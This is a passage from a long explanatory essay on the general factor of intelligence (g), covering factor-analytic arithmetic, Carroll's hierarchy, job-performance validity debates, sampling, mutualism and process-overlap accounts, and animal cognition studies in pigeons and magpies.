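This is Spearman's tetrad rule, which he worked out fully in the 1920s. Real data can violate it. If puzzles and memory both drew on visual skill, and this raised their correlation from 0.30 to 0.50, the first product would be 0.28 and the others would still be 0.168. No single factor could then account for all six correlations.

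The four school subjects in Spearman's 1904 table fit the rule fairly closely, with products of 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47. But he had already noticed an exception when he compared two Latin exercises with two French ones. The element common to the Latin pair correlated at only 0.86 with the element common to the French pair. He calculated that 26% of what each pair had in common belonged to that language alone. Later psychologists found many more violations in larger data sets. Spearman's original theory, in which every test measured one general factor and something unique to that test, was too simple, and he reluctantly accepted group factors, which only some tests share.

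### What the arithmetic guarantees

A general factor doesn't disappear from the analysis when the tetrad rule fails. One common method, principal component analysis, looks for the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from person to person. To stop the sum growing just because the weights do, the squares of the weights must add up to 1. The variance of the sum is

Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ rᵢⱼ

where wᵢ is the weight of test i and rᵢⱼ is the correlation between tests i and j (1 when i and j are the same test). Suppose that all the correlations are positive and some of the weights are negative. Making the negative weights positive turns every negative term in the sum into a positive one, so the variance goes up. The largest possible variance therefore needs weights that all have the same sign. A weight of zero can't be best either, since giving that test a little weight would add positive terms.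 So the first component must load positively on every test, whatever produced the correlations. (All the signs could be negative, but that is the same component turned upside down.)

It will usually look large as well. Take ten tests that all correlate at 0.3. The best weights are equal, and the first component's share of the total variance is

(1 + 9 × 0.3) / 10 = 37%

Each of the other nine components accounts for 7% of the variance. If the ten tests didn't correlate, every component would account for 10%. A factor model, which separates out the variance specific to each test, attributes 30% to the general factor for the same correlated tests, so reported shares depend partly on the method.

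A large share of the variance doesn't show that one factor is enough, either. Suppose three word tests and three spatial tests correlate at 0.5 within each group and only 0.1 between the groups. Most people would say that these tests measure two abilities. The first component still loads equally on all six tests and accounts for 38% of the variance, slightly more than in the previous example. A second component, which contrasts the word tests with the spatial tests, accounts for 28%.

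People who score well on one kind of mental test tend to score well on others. This is an empirical finding, and the general component follows from it mathematically. The correlations could have turned out differently. For example, people who spend more time reading have less time to practise arithmetic, so those who were unusually good with words could have been worse than average with numbers.

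A particular person's level of g is also hard to determine. In the four-test example, each person has four scores but five unknowns: their standing on g and on the four specific parts. The best weighted sum of the scores correlates with g at 0.89. Two researchers could each construct a set of g values that fits the model perfectly, and the two sets might correlate at only 0.57. With more tests, the sets would agree more closely. Researchers can still rank people roughly, but this problem means they can't determine from a table of correlations which real quantity, if any, g is.

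### Thurstone's factors and Carroll's hierarchy

The American psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1938 that there were seven primary mental abilities and no general one. His method relied on the fact that the same correlations can be described in more than one way. In the example with word and spatial tests, the first component has a loading of 0.62 on every test, and the second has loadings of +0.53 on the word tests and −0.53 on the spatial ones. If we treat these components as axes and rotate them by 45 degrees, one axis has loadings of 0.81 on the word tests and 0.06 on the spatial tests, and the other has the reverse. Both descriptions account for the same amount of variance, but the second has a verbal factor and a spatial factor, and nothing that looks like general intelligence.

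In *The Mismeasure of Man*, Gould relied heavily on this equivalence to argue that g could hardly be a thing in the head if rotating the axes made it vanish. This is a good objection to inferring causal g from factor analysis alone, because equally good fits don't show which description matches something real. It has much less force against psychometric g, which can be well defined even if other descriptions are possible, just as a country's average temperature is well defined even though we could report the north and south separately.

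Thurstone's separate factors also had a problem, because after the rotation each axis still has small loadings on the other group's tests. For the axes to run exactly through the two groups, the verbal and spatial factors have to correlate at 0.2, which is the correlation between the groups (0.1) divided by the correlation within them (0.5). Thurstone later let his factors correlate. The factors then have a positive manifold of their own, and a researcher can extract a general factor from it just as from test scores.

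Carroll built this into a theory with three levels in his 1993 book *Human Cognitive Abilities*. The bottom level contains many narrow skills, such as spelling or remembering a list of numbers. The middle level contains eight broad abilities, including reasoning, memory and visual perception, and the top level is g. A test is then related to g through its broad ability. If a test has a loading of 0.7 on memory, and memory has a loading of 0.5 on g, the test's loading on g is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35.

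Versions of this hierarchy now guide the design of most major intelligence tests, usually under the name Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* (McGrew, 2023) describes a disagreement between John Horn and Carroll about g. Horn thought g was a statistical abstraction that corresponded to no ability or mechanism in the brain. Carroll thought it might reflect something biological that affects how fast and efficiently people process information. But he also wrote that g might turn out to be "merely a mathematical artifact", which people who cite him in support of g often overlook.

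Horn objected to causal g, so he and Carroll could calculate the same general factor from the same table and still disagree about what it was. McGrew, who worked with both, analysed 46 tests of ability and school achievement and concluded that Carroll's hierarchy described them better than two prominent alternatives did. He also analysed broad abilities as a network of direct connections without g, an approach closer to one of the rival explanations of the positive manifold.

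### The same factor from different tests

g would be of little use, even as a summary, if it depended on which tests a psychologist chose. Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004), in *Just one g*, tested this in 436 adults, mostly twins raised apart and their relatives and spouses. Over a week, the adults took 42 tests in three sets, each by different designers. One set emphasised verbal knowledge and finding patterns in letters, another emphasised visual patterns, and the third was the widely used Wechsler scale. The researchers adjusted the scores for age and sex and extracted a separate g from each set. The three factors correlated at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00.

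Some of the reported agreement between estimates of g is automatic. Two weighted sums of the same scores will correlate almost perfectly if there are many tests and all the correlations and weights are positive. Johnson and colleagues point out that this theorem explains why different methods of extracting g from one set of tests agree so well. Their own result isn't automatic, because it compares different sets of tests. If tests correlated at 0.3 within each of two sets but at only 0.15 across the sets, then by Spearman's correction the two general factors would correlate at 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.5. A correlation near 1 between the factors means, roughly, that tests from different sets correlate about as strongly as different kinds of test within one set.

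*Still just 1 g* (2008) repeated the comparison with 500 Dutch seamen and five sets of tests. Many of the tests measured perception and dexterity, and few were verbal. The factors correlated at 0.95 or more, except when one came from the Cattell Culture Fair Test, which consists of four very similar pattern-completion tasks. Those correlations went as low as 0.77. So the choice of tests matters when the set is narrow, as one would expect if four similar puzzles partly measure skill at that kind of puzzle.

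These results strongly support psychometric g as a stable summary of such tests. They are weaker evidence for causal g, because if each test drew on many small abilities, two broad sets of tests would sample much the same mixture, and their general factors would agree even without causal g.

The results also leave room for other abilities. Johnson and colleagues say that g accounts for perhaps half of the variation in mental ability, and estimates of 40–50% are usual. The square of a test's loading on g gives the share of variation in that test that g accounts for, and this averages about 38% across the 42 loadings they report. The loadings ranged from 0.31, for tracing a path through a grid of dots, to 0.85, for working out relationships in a family tree. Their model fitted clearly worse when they removed the broad abilities and left only one g for each set of tests. They warn against treating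 the variation that g doesn't explain as noise, since much of it is consistent from one set of tests to another.

### Abilities that the tests leave out

A psychologist can give any of these tests in a room and score it in a few minutes. Economics from the Top Down objects that IQ tests leave out most of what people do, including sport, art and getting on with others. It treats intelligence as computation, and points out that catching a ball takes computation too. On this view, no measure can be complete, because someone can always invent another task.

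He also argues from averages. Garry Kasparov was vastly better at chess than most people, but his lead would shrink if we averaged in bridge and Go, and shrink further if we included everything else that people do. In a simulation where skill at one task was unrelated to skill at another, differences between people's average scores almost vanished as the number of tasks grew towards 10,000. He concludes that how much people differ in "general intelligence" depends on how many tasks the tester includes.

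But the simulation leaves out the positive manifold. If people's scores on each of n tasks have a variance of 1, and the tasks correlate at r on average, the variance of a person's average score is

(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If the correlation between tasks (r) is zero, the standard deviation of the average over 10,000 tasks is 0.01. If r is 0.3, it never falls below about 0.55, however many tasks we add. The post acknowledges that uncorrelated tasks are unrealistic and then uses a model in which neighbouring tasks correlate very strongly. But the argument depends on how strongly distant tasks correlate, which has to be measured.

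The objection about coverage is stronger. It counts against treating an IQ score as a measure of everything a person can do, though it doesn't undermine psychometric g as a summary of the tests people take and has little bearing on causal g. Nobody has tested a large group on close to the full range of human activity. Results for the skills researchers have tested only partly support the critics. The post says IQ tests exclude abilities such as music, but in the school Spearman studied, musical talent correlated at 0.51 to 0.63 with the academic subjects.

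Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences is the best-known attempt to include abilities that the tests omit. He recognises separate musical, bodily and interpersonal intelligences, among others, and defines an intelligence as a potential for processing information that a culture can activate to solve problems or create things it values. These abilities would be evidence against psychometric g only if they were nearly unrelated to one another and to ordinary test scores. If they merely correlate less strongly than vocabulary and arithmetic do, they can be added to Carroll's hierarchy as further broad abilities, as some researchers have proposed for emotional intelligence. Holden and Tanenbaum are sympathetic to Gardner's aims but say that his theory is in many cases hard to test and therefore hard to support with evidence.

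Robert Sternberg's 1985 triarchic theory is closer to the survival view. He defines intelligence as mental activity directed at adapting to, choosing and shaping the real environments that matter in one's life. Someone who sees that a job is going badly and finds a better one would be using intelligence in this sense. The theory's three parts cover the mental processes people use to solve problems, how they deal with new experience, and how they cope with practical life. It allows adaptive behaviour to vary between cultures, but it too has been hard to turn into tests that clinicians can use.

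Like Gardner, Sternberg disputes that g is the whole of intelligence. He objects to how people interpret psychometric g, and the correlations between test scores would stand even if he were right. His objection bears only indirectly on causal g, because one real capacity could underlie ordinary test scores while practical or musical skill depended on something else.

### Predicting success at school and work

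A stable psychometric g is useful outside the testing room only if it predicts something there, and it predicts schoolwork best. *Are cognitive g and academic achievement g one and the same g?* compared a general factor from ability tests with one from tests of school achievement. In two samples, one with nearly 5,000 people aged from about 5 to 19, the average correlation between the two factors was 0.83. That is very high, but the two kinds of test overlap, since both reward a good vocabulary, and schooling may improve scores on ability tests.

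Estimates of the correlation between general ability and job performance have fallen a lot. In 1998 the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put it at 0.51, which became the standard figure. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues lowered the estimate to 0.31 in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022). *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) then combined 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and got 0.22. If both scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.51 means that someone with above-average ability has a 67% chance of above-average job performance. The chance is 60% at 0.31 and 57% at 0.22.

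Much of the disagreement is about statistical corrections. The uncorrected correlation in the 2023 analysis was only 0.16. One correction allows for unreliable ratings by supervisors, using the same method as Spearman's formula. Another allows for range restriction, which arises because researchers can measure job performance only among people who were hired. Suppose that test scores and performance correlate at 0.5 among all applicants, and a firm hires the top-scoring half. The correlation among those hired will be only about 0.33, so researchers have to adjust it upwards to learn how useful the test was.

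Sackett and his co-authors argued that earlier researchers had made this adjustment too freely. In many studies, employees took the test after they were hired, and the employer hadn't used it to choose them, so their scores had probably lost little of their range. *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* defends the higher figures, arguing that employers may have selected for ability in other ways and that the new estimates don't account for job complexity. *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* also defends the adjustment and denies that the true figure is much lower. Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues restated the case for testing in *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (2025).

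How performance is measured seems to matter at least as much. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* reports that in a large US Army study, general ability correlated at 0.15 with ratings by supervisors and fellow soldiers but at 0.65 with proficiency at soldiering, after correction for range restriction. Ratings may partly reflect effort or likeability. An employer who cares about those things will still get less help from an ability test than the old figure suggested. Sackett and colleagues think selection tests remain useful. HumRRO's *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance?* reports their finding that structured interviews, in which interviewers ask every candidate the same planned questions, may predict performance better.

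The lower figures mean that psychometric g has less practical value at work, but they don't affect the correlations between tests. Even the old figure of 0.51 wouldn't have established causal g. A pupil's average mark in ten subjects usually helps predict the mark in an eleventh, whether the marks depend on one capacity or on many overlapping ones.

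## Competing explanations of the general factor

Several mechanisms could explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. One real capacity might contribute to every test, as defenders of causal g believe. Different tests might draw on overlapping sets of small, independent elements. Abilities that start out separate might help each other grow during childhood. Or many tests might depend on some of the same processes for controlling attention. All four mechanisms can produce the same table of correlations.

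### One common cause

Spearman thought that g came from a kind of mental energy. Later psychologists suggested that it came from brain size, how quickly or efficiently people process information, or working memory, which holds information in mind while a person uses it. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, accept that such things play a major role in intelligence, but point out that psychologists haven't generally accepted any of them as the single cause of g.

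In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (2017), van der Maas, Kan and colleagues use thermometers to explain what a common cause would be. If we put several mediocre thermometers in each of a series of rooms, their readings will correlate, because the temperature of each room affects all the thermometers in it. We can check this explanation by heating a room and seeing whether all its thermometers rise. Psychologists have no agreed way of raising g to see whether all test scores rise with it.

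Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, regard the condition of the brain's white matter, the fibres that connect its regions, as a promising candidate for explaining g. But it accounts for only about 10% of the variation in g (a correlation of about 0.32). Imprecise brain measurements may understate the connection, but most of the variation remains unexplained.

A common cause could be a property that affects many separate abilities, rather than an ability that people use. Arthur Jensen, a leading defender of g, thought g might reflect a property such as mental speed, and denied that it was a mental process like perception or memory. A faster processor similarly runs every program on a computer faster, even if the programs share no code. This version of causal g is easier to reconcile with cases in which brain damage destroys one ability and spares others, since abilities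 that all depend on speed can still fail separately.

### Many small elements

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear without any general cause. He supposed that the mind contains many independent elements, which he called bonds, and that each test uses a random sample of them.

Imagine that each person tosses 10,000 coins, and that a head means the matching element works well. A person's vocabulary score is the number of heads among 6,400 of the coins, and their arithmetic score is the number among 4,900. If we choose each set of coins at random, we can expect the two tests to share 49% of the 6,400 vocabulary coins, or 3,136. The variance of a test's scores is proportional to the number of coins it uses, and the covariance of two tests (the shared variation from which we calculate their correlation) is proportional to the number they share. The correlation is therefore

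3,136 / √(6,400 × 4,900) = 0.56

In general, if two tests use shares p₁ and p₂ of a pool of N elements, they share about N × p₁ × p₂ of them, and the expected correlation is

r = Np₁p₂ / √(Np₁ × Np₂) = √(p₁p₂)

If vocabulary, arithmetic, puzzles and memory use 64%, 49%, 36% and 25% of the pool, the square roots of these shares are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. These are the loadings in the earlier four-test example, so all six expected correlations are exactly the same as in that example.

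In this model, a person's total number of heads over the whole pool behaves like g. It correlates with scores on each test, for example at 0.8 with vocabulary and 0.7 with arithmetic. But the total doesn't cause anything. Changing one coin from tails to heads raises the total by one, but improves scores only on the tests that use that coin. A high loading means that a test uses a large share of the pool.

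Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn extended Thomson's model in 2009. Kovacs and Conway quote their conclusion that "there is no statistical means of distinguishing between" sampling models and models with a general cause.

Jensen and the psychologist Hans Eysenck therefore looked for other evidence against sampling. They objected that some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, although a narrow test should use few elements. They also pointed to digit span tests, in which people repeat a list of numbers in order or in reverse. The two versions seem likely to share most of their elements, but scores on them correlate only modestly. Finally, brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares others, whereas losing a random 5% of the pool would slightly lower scores on every test.

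Van der Maas and colleagues doubt whether all these findings are robust. The objections are also strongest against the simplest version of Thomson's theory, in which each test uses a random set of elements. If the elements for language are close together in the brain, an injury there will harm language far more than other skills. A test that looks narrow might also use many elements, which nobody can observe directly. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test. Thomson's account implies that tests that each used only one element would not correlate, but such tests seem impossible to make.

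### Abilities that help each other grow

Van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006 that many abilities support each other as they develop, an idea they called mutualism. For example, a child with a good short-term memory finds it easier to learn strategies for solving problems, and good strategies help the child use memory more efficiently. Van der Maas and colleagues compared the mind to a lake. If clean water helps plants and fish, and these help keep the water clean, measures of the lake's health will correlate even though no single "lake factor" causes them.

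Their equation for the growth of an ability comes from ecology:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ, added up over every ability j other than i

- xᵢ is the current level of ability i, and dxᵢ/dt is how fast it is growing.
- aᵢ sets the speed of growth.
- Kᵢ stands for the resources available to that ability, such as the size and speed of the relevant part of the brain. It is the level the ability would reach without help.
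- Mᵢⱼ is how strongly ability j helps ability i.

Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero. Dividing it by aᵢxᵢ/Kᵢ leaves

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

so each ability ends up at its own resource level plus the help it gets from the others. The speed of growth doesn't affect the final levels.

Suppose there are just two abilities, vocabulary and reasoning, and each helps the other with a strength of 0.3. Solving the two equations gives

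x₁ = (K₁ + 0.3K₂) / 0.91 and x₂ = (K₂ + 0.3K₁) / 0.91

If a child has resources of 10 for both vocabulary and reasoning, both abilities end up at about 14.3. If another child has 12 for vocabulary and 10 for reasoning, the abilities end up at about 16.5 and 14.9. The second child reasons better than the first with the same resources for reasoning.

Suppose the two kinds of resources vary independently between children and have equal variance. The covariance of the final abilities is then proportional to 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, and each ability's variance is proportional to 1 + 0.3² = 1.09. The correlation is 0.6 / 1.09, or about 0.55, although the resources don't correlate.

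The more abilities there are, the less they need to help each other to produce a given correlation. If ten abilities all help each other with a strength of 0.06, every pair correlates at about 0.30. Abilities can still correlate positively when some of them hinder each other, as when a child spends so much time on chess that other skills suffer, provided that most of the effects are helpful. With ten abilities, the strength must stay below 1/9, or the abilities would grow without limit.

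Under mutualism, abilities start out uncorrelated, so their correlations should grow during childhood, as Lecerf, Döll and Bastien (2023) explain in *Investigating the Structure of the French WISC–V for Five Age Groups*. An older idea, the differentiation hypothesis, implies that the correlations shrink. The psychologist Gilles Gignac argued against mutualism on the grounds that g is already stable from about age three, and van der Maas and Kan replied that his main premise was wrong. Even if Gignac is right about the age, abilities could have interacted before then, but this would be hard to check because tests of very young children predict their later intelligence poorly.

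A more direct test follows the same children over time. In a study published in 2026, Ren and colleagues tested 160 primary school pupils in China three times. They looked at whether pupils who were above their own usual level in associative learning (forming and reorganising connections between pieces of information) were later above their usual level in abstract reasoning, and vice versa. They concluded that the two abilities reinforce each other. But *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence* (2026) reanalyses the study using simulated data and disputes this conclusion. Even a firm result would not rule out other explanations, such as a good teacher improving both abilities, one sooner than the other.

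*Beyond Structure and Change* (2026) reports that g described differences between children well but did not by itself organise the changes within each child. The interactions between abilities also varied during development. If that is right, the original model is too simple, because it gives every child the same fixed values of M.

### Processes that many tests share

Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory, a modern account similar to Thomson's, divides the elements into two kinds. Executive processes, which control attention and keep a goal in mind, contribute to many kinds of test. Other processes are specific to one domain, such as language or spatial thinking. As Burgoyne and colleagues (2022) explain, the executive processes make all the tests correlate, and the specific ones make similar tests correlate more strongly.

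For example, suppose that there are 100 executive processes, 100 language processes and 100 spatial processes, all varying independently. Each language test uses a random 60 of the executive processes and a random 60 of the language processes, and each spatial test uses a random 60 of the executive processes and a random 60 of the spatial ones. Two language tests share on average 36 processes of each kind, so they correlate at 72 / 120 = 0.60. A language test and a spatial test share on average only 36 executive processes, so they correlate at 36 / 120 = 0.30. These correlations fit a hierarchy with g at the top and two broad abilities below it, although the example contains no general ability. Kovacs and Conway have confirmed with simulations of their own model that a hierarchy with a general factor fits such data.

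They also use the theory to explain why g accounts for more of the differences among people with low scores than among people with high scores. Weak executive processes can hold a person back on almost every test. For example, someone who loses track of the instructions may fail a puzzle even if their spatial skills are good. People with strong executive processes have more chance to show where their specific skills differ.

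Process overlap is an alternative to causal g only if the executive processes are separate and vary at least partly independently. If they always varied together, they would amount to a single cause. Spearman's phrase "group of Functions" would fit the theory in either case.

Each of the four accounts can make ten different tests correlate at 0.3:

| Account | What would produce the correlations |
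|---|---|
| Common cause | Every test has a loading of 0.55 on one real capacity |
| Sampling | Every test uses a random 30% of the elements |
| Mutualism | Ten abilities help each other with a strength of 0.06 |
| Process overlap | Every test uses 60 of 100 executive processes and 60 specific ones that no other test uses |

### Which statistical model fits best

Researchers have tried to decide between the accounts by comparing how well different statistical models fit test scores. A factor model attributes the correlations between tests to unobserved factors, while a network model connects the tests directly. The strength of each connection is a partial correlation, the correlation that remains between two tests after allowing for all the others. Lecerf and colleagues mention two earlier analyses of the Wechsler adult scale in which a network model fitted better than a hierarchical model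 with g at the top.

In a higher-order model, such as Carroll's hierarchy, g affects test scores only through broad abilities. In a bi-factor model, g and the narrower factors all affect the scores directly. Bi-factor models outperform higher-order models in more than 90% of published comparisons, even though they are less consistent with the theory that g is a single cause. Kan, Psychogyiopoulos and colleagues (2024) investigated this puzzle in *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?*

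Kan and colleagues simulated 1,000 sets of scores from a higher-order factor model, 1,000 from a bi-factor model and 1,000 from a network model. Each set had 15 tests and 1,425 people, like a German sample for the Wechsler scale. They fitted all three models to every set. About 95% of the time, the usual statistical criteria identified the model that had produced the data. When the scores came from a network, the bi-factor model always beat the higher-order one. So when a bi-factor model beats a higher-order one on real data, that doesn't show that it describes the real mechanism, because a network would also produce that result.

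Kan and colleagues think a network is the more plausible explanation, because bi-factor models fit real scores imperfectly, in much the same way as they fit the scores simulated from a network. But they accept that researchers can't identify the true mechanism from statistics alone, because someone who believes in g can always propose a slightly different factor model that fits equally well.

The same problem arises with network models. Suppose that a single cause makes ten tests correlate at 0.3. A network that connects every pair of tests with a partial correlation of

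0.3 / (1 + 8 × 0.3) = 0.09

fits these scores perfectly, although none of the tests affects any other. A good fit for a network model is therefore weak evidence against causal g.

Network analysis can still help researchers choose which abilities to study as possible influences on the others. In *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures*, McGrew, Schneider and colleagues (2023) analysed the Woodcock–Johnson test scores of people aged 9 to 19. They suggest that working memory and the control of attention may be central to the network, which fits process overlap theory. But the connections have no direction, so being central doesn't show that these abilities influence the others.

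### Training and schooling

Researchers should learn more from changing one ability and measuring the others than from fitting models to correlations. If one cause affects every test, raising it should raise all the scores. If sampling or process overlap is right, improving an element should raise scores on the tests that use it. If mutualism is right, a lasting improvement in one ability should eventually improve the others.

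Training in one skill usually does little for others. Van der Maas and colleagues describe transfer as often weak and limited to related abilities, and McGrew and colleagues say that attempts to raise g have largely failed. Working memory is a particularly useful case because some psychologists have proposed it as the common cause and others link it to the executive processes. Both views imply that improving working memory should also improve reasoning. But practice at remembering lists may just teach people tricks for remembering lists, so a failure to transfer counts against these views only if the training improved working memory itself.

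Mutualism is compatible with weak transfer, so the disappointing results don't count against it, but they don't support it either. In the example with ten abilities, a lasting increase in the resources for one ability raises each of the others by only about 12% as much as it raises that one. Even if training raised one ability by a full standard deviation, an experiment would need more than 1,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect on another. The final levels depend only on K and M, so practice that changes neither would have only a temporary effect.

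Schooling is harder to interpret because it trains many abilities at once. It might raise a common cause, improve thousands of separate elements, or improve several abilities that then help each other. Achievement and ability could also affect each other, but *Cross-Lagged Relationships Between Cognitive Ability and Math Achievement* reports that studies of this question often measured pupils only twice or used small samples.

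The pattern of gains across tests is more informative than an overall gain. If schooling acted only through a common cause and raised it by one standard deviation, scores in the four-test example would rise by 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 standard deviations, in line with the loadings. Historical gains in IQ scores, known as the Flynn effect, don't follow this pattern. Researchers often attribute them partly to better schooling, along with nutrition and medical care. Kovacs and Conway report gains of up to 15 points per generation on Raven's matrices, a test of completing visual patterns, but only 2 or 3 points in half a century on tests such as vocabulary and mental arithmetic. A rise in one general capacity should have raised scores substantially on all these tests. Some defenders of g accept that the gains are independent of g, so evidence that schooling raises scores isn't enough to show that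 schooling raises g.

### Rising scores and weaker correlations in Austria

If abilities are becoming more specialised, average scores could rise while the correlations between tests weaken. Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues (2024), in *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g*, looked for this pattern in 1,392 Austrian residents aged 14 to 85. A test publisher had given them the same six subtests, covering numbers, words, mental rotation and memory, in 2005, 2011 or 2018.

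Between 2005 and 2018, average scores on the six subtests rose by 0.66 to 0.91 standard deviations. The R² of a single-factor model, which the researchers used as an index of how strongly the subtests went together, fell from 0.908 to 0.901 and then to 0.892. This small drop was not statistically significant. The test-takers also changed. The share with at least a university entrance qualification rose from 34% to 58%, and the 2005 group didn't match the population in age and sex.

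*Inconsistent Flynn effect patterns may be due to a decreasing positive manifold* (2024) reports a larger decline. It compares two samples, from 2005 and 2024, totaling 1,267 people. Scores rose on all six subtests, while R² fell by 0.037 to 0.066, depending on the analysis. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* (Oberleiter, Wurzer and colleagues, 2025) describes this decline as statistically significant.

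But they found no such decline in their own study of 204 Austrian Air Force pilots and air traffic controllers tested between 1992 and 2016. Scores rose on most subtests, and the correlations showed no systematic change. The air force had selected them partly for high ability, which narrows the range of scores and makes a change in correlations harder to detect. The result therefore doesn't refute a decline in the general population, but it means the evidence for one comes mainly from a single test in one country.

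Even a real decline wouldn't show which account of g is correct. The researchers suggest that modern education and work encourage people to specialise. But the 2024 comparison found the largest gains among people with low scores, so differences in a common cause may have shrunk. Suppose two tests each have a loading of 0.7 on g, so they correlate at 0.49. If the variance of g fell by 20% and everything else stayed the same, the correlation would fall to about 0.43. Weaker links between developing abilities, or tests that share fewer elements, would have a similar effect.

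### Shared genes

Genetic studies can show whether the DNA differences that go with high scores on one test also go with high scores on others. Researchers usually start with a separate genome-wide study of each test, which looks for links between scores and very large numbers of DNA differences. They then estimate the genetic correlations between tests and fit factor models to them. *Circulatory proteins relate cardiovascular disease to cognitive performance* describes a genetic g calculated from seven tests in UK Biobank, a large health study. The number of people who took each test ranged from 11,263 to 331,679.

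A single genetic factor doesn't always fit well. *Genomic insights into the shared and distinct genetic architecture of cognitive function* (2024) analyses 12 UK Biobank tests. A model with one genetic factor scored 0.71 on a standard index of fit, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually look for at least 0.95. A model with three correlated factors scored 0.96. The two most similar factors, which both involved reasoning, had a genetic correlation of 0.65, indicating that their genetic overlap is substantial but far from complete.

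*The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability* (2025) also extracts a single genetic factor from 12 tests, but states that a hierarchy with verbal and nonverbal factors would fit better. *Multivariate genome-wide analysis reveals shared genetic architecture and brain structural correlates* (2025) uses a single factor for six measures, with loadings of 0.99 for intelligence, 0.88 for executive function and 0.78 for processing speed. The 0.99 loading is not very surprising, since a measure of intelligence is already meant to capture what different mental tasks have in common.

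Abilities can be genetically correlated without a common cause. In the mutualism example with two abilities, suppose one set of genes affects only the resources for vocabulary and a separate set affects only those for reasoning. A gene that adds 1 to the vocabulary resources raises final vocabulary by 1.10 and final reasoning by 0.33. If each set accounts for the same amount of variation, the final abilities have a genetic correlation of about 0.55. A sampling model can also produce genetic correlations, because genes that affect one element would influence every test that uses it.

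The effects of individual DNA differences could be a better test. If a difference acts only through a common cause, its effects on the four tests should be proportional to their loadings, 8:7:6:5. If many of the differences linked to g had a large effect on one group of tests and smaller effects on the rest, a common cause would look less plausible.

### If there is no single cause

Psychometric g would still be a good summary of test scores even if nothing in the brain corresponded to it. McGrew and colleagues compare g to an engine's horsepower rating. A buyer can learn a lot about a car from the rating, but horsepower results from the fuel, ignition, cooling and other systems working together and isn't a separate part that a mechanic could repair. Similarly, Kan and colleagues compare g to general health, which sums up a person's condition without causing any of their symptoms.

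On this view, g is also like the consumer price index discussed earlier. A government can use the index to adjust pensions, and an employer can use IQ scores to predict performance, but neither number explains what it summarises. Kovacs and Conway (2019) conclude that we should interpret IQ as an index of specific abilities.

Even if g is only an index of test performance, it can correlate with brain measurements and genes. If mutualism is right, genes that affect the resources for vocabulary will correlate with g, because vocabulary contributes to g and helps other abilities grow. If process overlap is right, brain research may identify executive processes that matter for many tests. Finding a brain region or gene that correlates with g would therefore not establish that g causes test performance.

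The rival accounts only partly support the disunity claim. They imply that no single capacity explains test scores, but not that human abilities are unrelated. Mutualism even links abilities closely, since each grows partly because of the others. Existing evidence also does not rule out causal g.

The difference matters most to someone who wants to help a struggling pupil. A teacher may be able to tell from a low IQ score that the pupil is likely to find several subjects hard. But if g is only an index, the teacher can't improve it directly and would do better to find out whether the pupil has trouble with vocabulary, attention or something else.

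## Individual differences in animals and people, and whether ability aids survival

Nearly everyone who takes an intelligence test uses language and has been to school, and either could help produce the positive manifold. Animals have neither, so if individual animals that do well on one task also tend to do well on others, language and schooling can't be the whole explanation. Researchers can also follow animals in the wild, or breed them for an ability, and see whether the more able ones live longer or leave more offspring.

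### Pigeons, magpies and dogs

In *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) gave 22 pigeons four touchscreen tasks. The birds learned which food picture went with which animal picture, remembered a red or green circle for up to eight seconds, and pecked a circle when it lit up, which measured their reaction time. In a reversal task, they learned which of two coloured circles brought food when pecked, and then had to switch each time the researchers swapped the colours.

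Flaim and Blaisdell expected all the correlations to be positive, but some were close to zero, and birds with fast reactions tended to do worse on one of the two memory measures. When the analysis included every measure, it gave two components of similar size, and neither had positive loadings on every measure. When the researchers left out reaction time, all the other measures loaded positively on a first component, which accounted for 44–45% of the variance.

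They left it out because, in people, decision time is related to g more consistently than movement time is, and the pigeon task couldn't separate the two. But two of the four remaining measures come from the same memory task, and the picture task had a loading of no more than 0.25. The component therefore mostly describes memory and reversal learning, which is weak support for a general factor.

*Investigating the relationship between physical cognitive tasks and a social cognitive task* (Blackburn, Ashton and colleagues, 2024) tested wild magpies in Western Australia on three "physical" tasks and one social task. In the physical tasks, a bird had to learn which of two shades marked the lid covering the cheese, remember over three days which of eight wells held cheese, and choose the larger of two amounts. In the social task, the bird watched a person hide cheese in a well and then searched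 for it.

Among the 36 magpies that completed all the tasks, the physical tasks had loadings of 0.63 to 0.79 on a first component that accounted for 41% of the variance. The social task had a loading of only 0.29 on that component and dominated a second one. In an earlier study of the same species, with four physical tasks and no social one, the first component accounted for 64.6% of the variance. Blackburn and colleagues tentatively conclude that magpies have separate physical and social domains, but they note that, with only one social task, they can't be sure it differed from the others because it was social.

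None of the six correlations between the magpies' scores on the tasks was statistically significant, and luck must have affected some of the scores. The spatial memory score, for instance, was the total number of wells a bird searched on three days, but on the first two days the magpies did not do reliably better than chance.

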